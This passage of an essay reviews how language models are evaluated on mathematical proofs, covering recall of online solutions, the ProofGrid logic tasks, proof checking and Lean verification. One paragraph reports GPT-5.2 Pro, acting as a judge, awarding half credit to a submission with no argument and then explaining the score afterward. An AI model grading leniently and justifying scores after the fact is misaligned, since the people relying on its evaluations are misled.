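Less extreme cases are harder to classify, such as when a harness generates hundreds of drafts and submits one that passes a checker. The whole system has then produced a valid proof, but the model on its own may be poor at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Drawing conclusions about the model requires knowing how many drafts it wrote and what selected among them.

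### Problems with and without online solutions

QEDBench's reworded problems offer a partial test of recall. The average human grade was 0.826 on the 88 problems with online solutions and 0.809 on the 126 without, and the pass rates were 70.4% and 69.3%, respectively.

The difference was also small for most individual models. It was 0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.009 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and zero for GPT-5 Pro. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the largest difference, 0.067, which could still be chance. o3-deep-research could search the web, and its prompt encouraged it to check lemmas there, but it scored 0.002 lower on the problems with online solutions. If models succeeded mainly by finding published solutions, this one should have done clearly better on those problems.

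The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from recall. The published statistics are compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.05, and the true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats five models' attempts at the same problem as independent. The two groups also contain different problems, which could hide a benefit if the ones with online solutions were harder. Models scored 0.19 lower on problems with online solutions in combinatorics and 0.10 higher in discrete mathematics, though some of these groups are very small. In abstract algebra, which had 21 problems with online solutions and 20 without, the difference was 0.009.

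The comparison also does not measure robustness, because no model attempted the original wording. Measuring it would require giving the same model both versions. GTBench came closer to such a test with nine altered graph theory problems, on which average accuracy was only slightly lower than on the originals.

Gonzalez and colleagues draw two conclusions that seem to conflict but are about different kinds of retrieval. In the main text, they describe the models as operating "primarily as retrieval engines", referring to the advanced theorems that models cite when a course would expect an elementary derivation. In an appendix, they conclude that success on QEDBench reflects genuine deduction and not memorisation of whole solutions.

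Citing a theorem is normal in mathematics, so it's a weak reason to deny that a model is reasoning. Automatic judges also gave only slightly lower scores when told to penalise such citations, with Gemini 3.0 Pro's average falling from 0.957 to 0.926. Some examples in the main text are ordinary mistakes. In one, models assumed a graph was finite, which their induction needed in order to end, although the problem was about arbitrary graphs. The assumption makes their proofs invalid, but the models weren't retrieving anything.

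### Proofs in an unfamiliar notation

ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, reduces the role of recall in a different way, by using pure logic. A typical problem asks the model to prove "B or D" from the premises that A implies B, not-A implies C, and C implies D. If A is true, B is true, and if A is false, C is true and so is D. Most of the tasks use a small proof language in which the model has to name the rule behind each step.

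The table shows percentage scores on five of the tasks:

- Short proofs: write proofs for 400 problems, usually with about three variables such as A and B.
- Circuit proofs: write proofs for 200 problems in which a logic circuit gives the wrong output and the model must prove that at least one component is faulty. These typically have 18 variables.
- Missing parts: fill in formulas and rule names that the researchers removed from 300 proofs.
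- Checking short proofs: decide whether each of 300 proofs is correct and, if not, locate and classify the first error.
- Checking long proofs: do the same for 50 proofs with 720 to 987 lines.

| Model | Short proofs | Circuit proofs | Missing parts | Checking short proofs | Checking long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 64 |
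| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 14 | 89 | 92 | 65 |
| o3 | 80 | 39 | 75 | 82 | not tested |
| o4-mini | 57 | 2 | 49 | 79 | not tested |

The first three score columns come from a checker that tolerates small slips. With a strict checker, GPT-5.2's score on the circuit proofs falls from 87% to 12%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the short proofs falls from 94% to 60%. In one case, Gemini explained a correct strategy in English but wrote an invalid proof because it misread how the language groups "P and Q and R". Under the language's rules, this means "P and (Q and R)", so the left part is P, but Gemini took it to be "P and Q".

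An algorithm generated the problems, so the exact proofs are very unlikely to be in any model's training data. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the models did not recall whole proofs. They are weaker evidence of inventiveness, because many of the short problems reduce to a few cases (three variables have only eight combinations of true and false) and the circuit problems all follow one template. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that a model that works out how to solve one circuit problem may be able to solve the rest, at least up to a certain size. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly every short problem but only 14% of the circuit problems, so skill at short proofs does not guarantee success on longer ones in the same language.

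The scores for checking long proofs suggest that the models are very bad at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. The researchers inserted a single error into each of 9 of the 50 proofs and left the other 41 correct, so a judge that called every proof correct would be right about validity 82% of the time. On the simpler question of whether a proof was valid, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 69% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 48%. GPT-5.4 made 26 mistakes, at most 9 of them on the flawed proofs, so it must have rejected at least 17 of the 41 correct ones.

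The long proofs average about 840 lines, while the short writing problems usually need fewer than 40, so these figures do not show that models write proofs much better than they check them. On short proofs, the top three models were nearly as good at checking as at writing, and o4-mini was much better at checking. The results for long proofs mostly show that models lose track of long, deeply nested arguments. On AdvancedMathBench, which used the same material for writing and checking, models that wrote better proofs rejected more of the invalid proofs but also more of the valid ones.

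Inconsistent verdicts are more troubling. One of the language's rules turns "not (not-A and C)" into "not-not-A or not-C". GPT-5 correctly objected to a proof step that went straight to "A or not-C", because removing the double negation takes a separate step, but it accepted a step with the same flaw in another proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report that models sometimes write a correct proof and then reject it when asked to check it. They argue that a rational person would soon notice such a conflict and settle on one view. That is plausible, but they didn't test people, and people who grade many exams are probably inconsistent at times too.

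### What happens inside the model

None of these tests can show how a model found its proof. Two systems can write the same proof by different methods, and a grader who sees only the proof can't tell which method each used. On a short logic problem, one system might check all eight combinations of true and false and turn the result into a proof by a fixed procedure, while another might spot the key step immediately.

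A model's own explanation doesn't settle whether it reasoned its way to an answer. QEDBench's judges had to give a score first and explain it in a second reply, so the explanation can't have influenced the score. When one submission contained only the problem statement and an error message, GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5 out of 1. It then wrote that the submission contained no mathematical argument and that the credit was for context and formatting. The model may have identified the missing argument before choosing the score, or only when it had to justify the score.

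Sometimes part of the search is visible. More than 10% of Claude Opus 4's proofs in ProofGrid contain comments such as "Wait" or "Let me restart with a clearer strategy". Proofs by Gemini models don't, but these models may also make false starts and leave them out, as mathematicians do when they publish.

To learn more about how a model produces a proof, researchers would have to measure its internal activity while it works, and change that activity to see whether the proof changes too. People could still disagree about which processes count as reasoning, and no proof would persuade someone who thinks reasoning must be conscious.

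### Relying on a proof

A machine-checked proof establishes its theorem even if the model recalled the proof or found it by brute search. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that once Lean has checked a proof, the only thing left to judge is whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant. Miranda therefore criticises QEDBench for measuring how well models grade written proofs, a skill that Lean may soon make unnecessary.

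This is right when a formal proof is practical, which it often isn't yet. The 18-page disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean for QEDBench but decided against it, partly because a model could prove a weaker or different statement and an expert would have to notice. Miranda wants evaluators to focus on this same problem.

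A reader who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. Most readers can't, so they also rely on the model's record on similar problems. For them, the different meanings of reasoning matter in practice. If the model's good record comes from theorems with published proofs, it may do worse on a new one. If it recites familiar arguments, it may miss that a user's sets are closed but not compact. If it judges proofs inconsistently, asking it to check its own work adds little assurance, so an important result needs a check by an independent expert or a proof in Lean.
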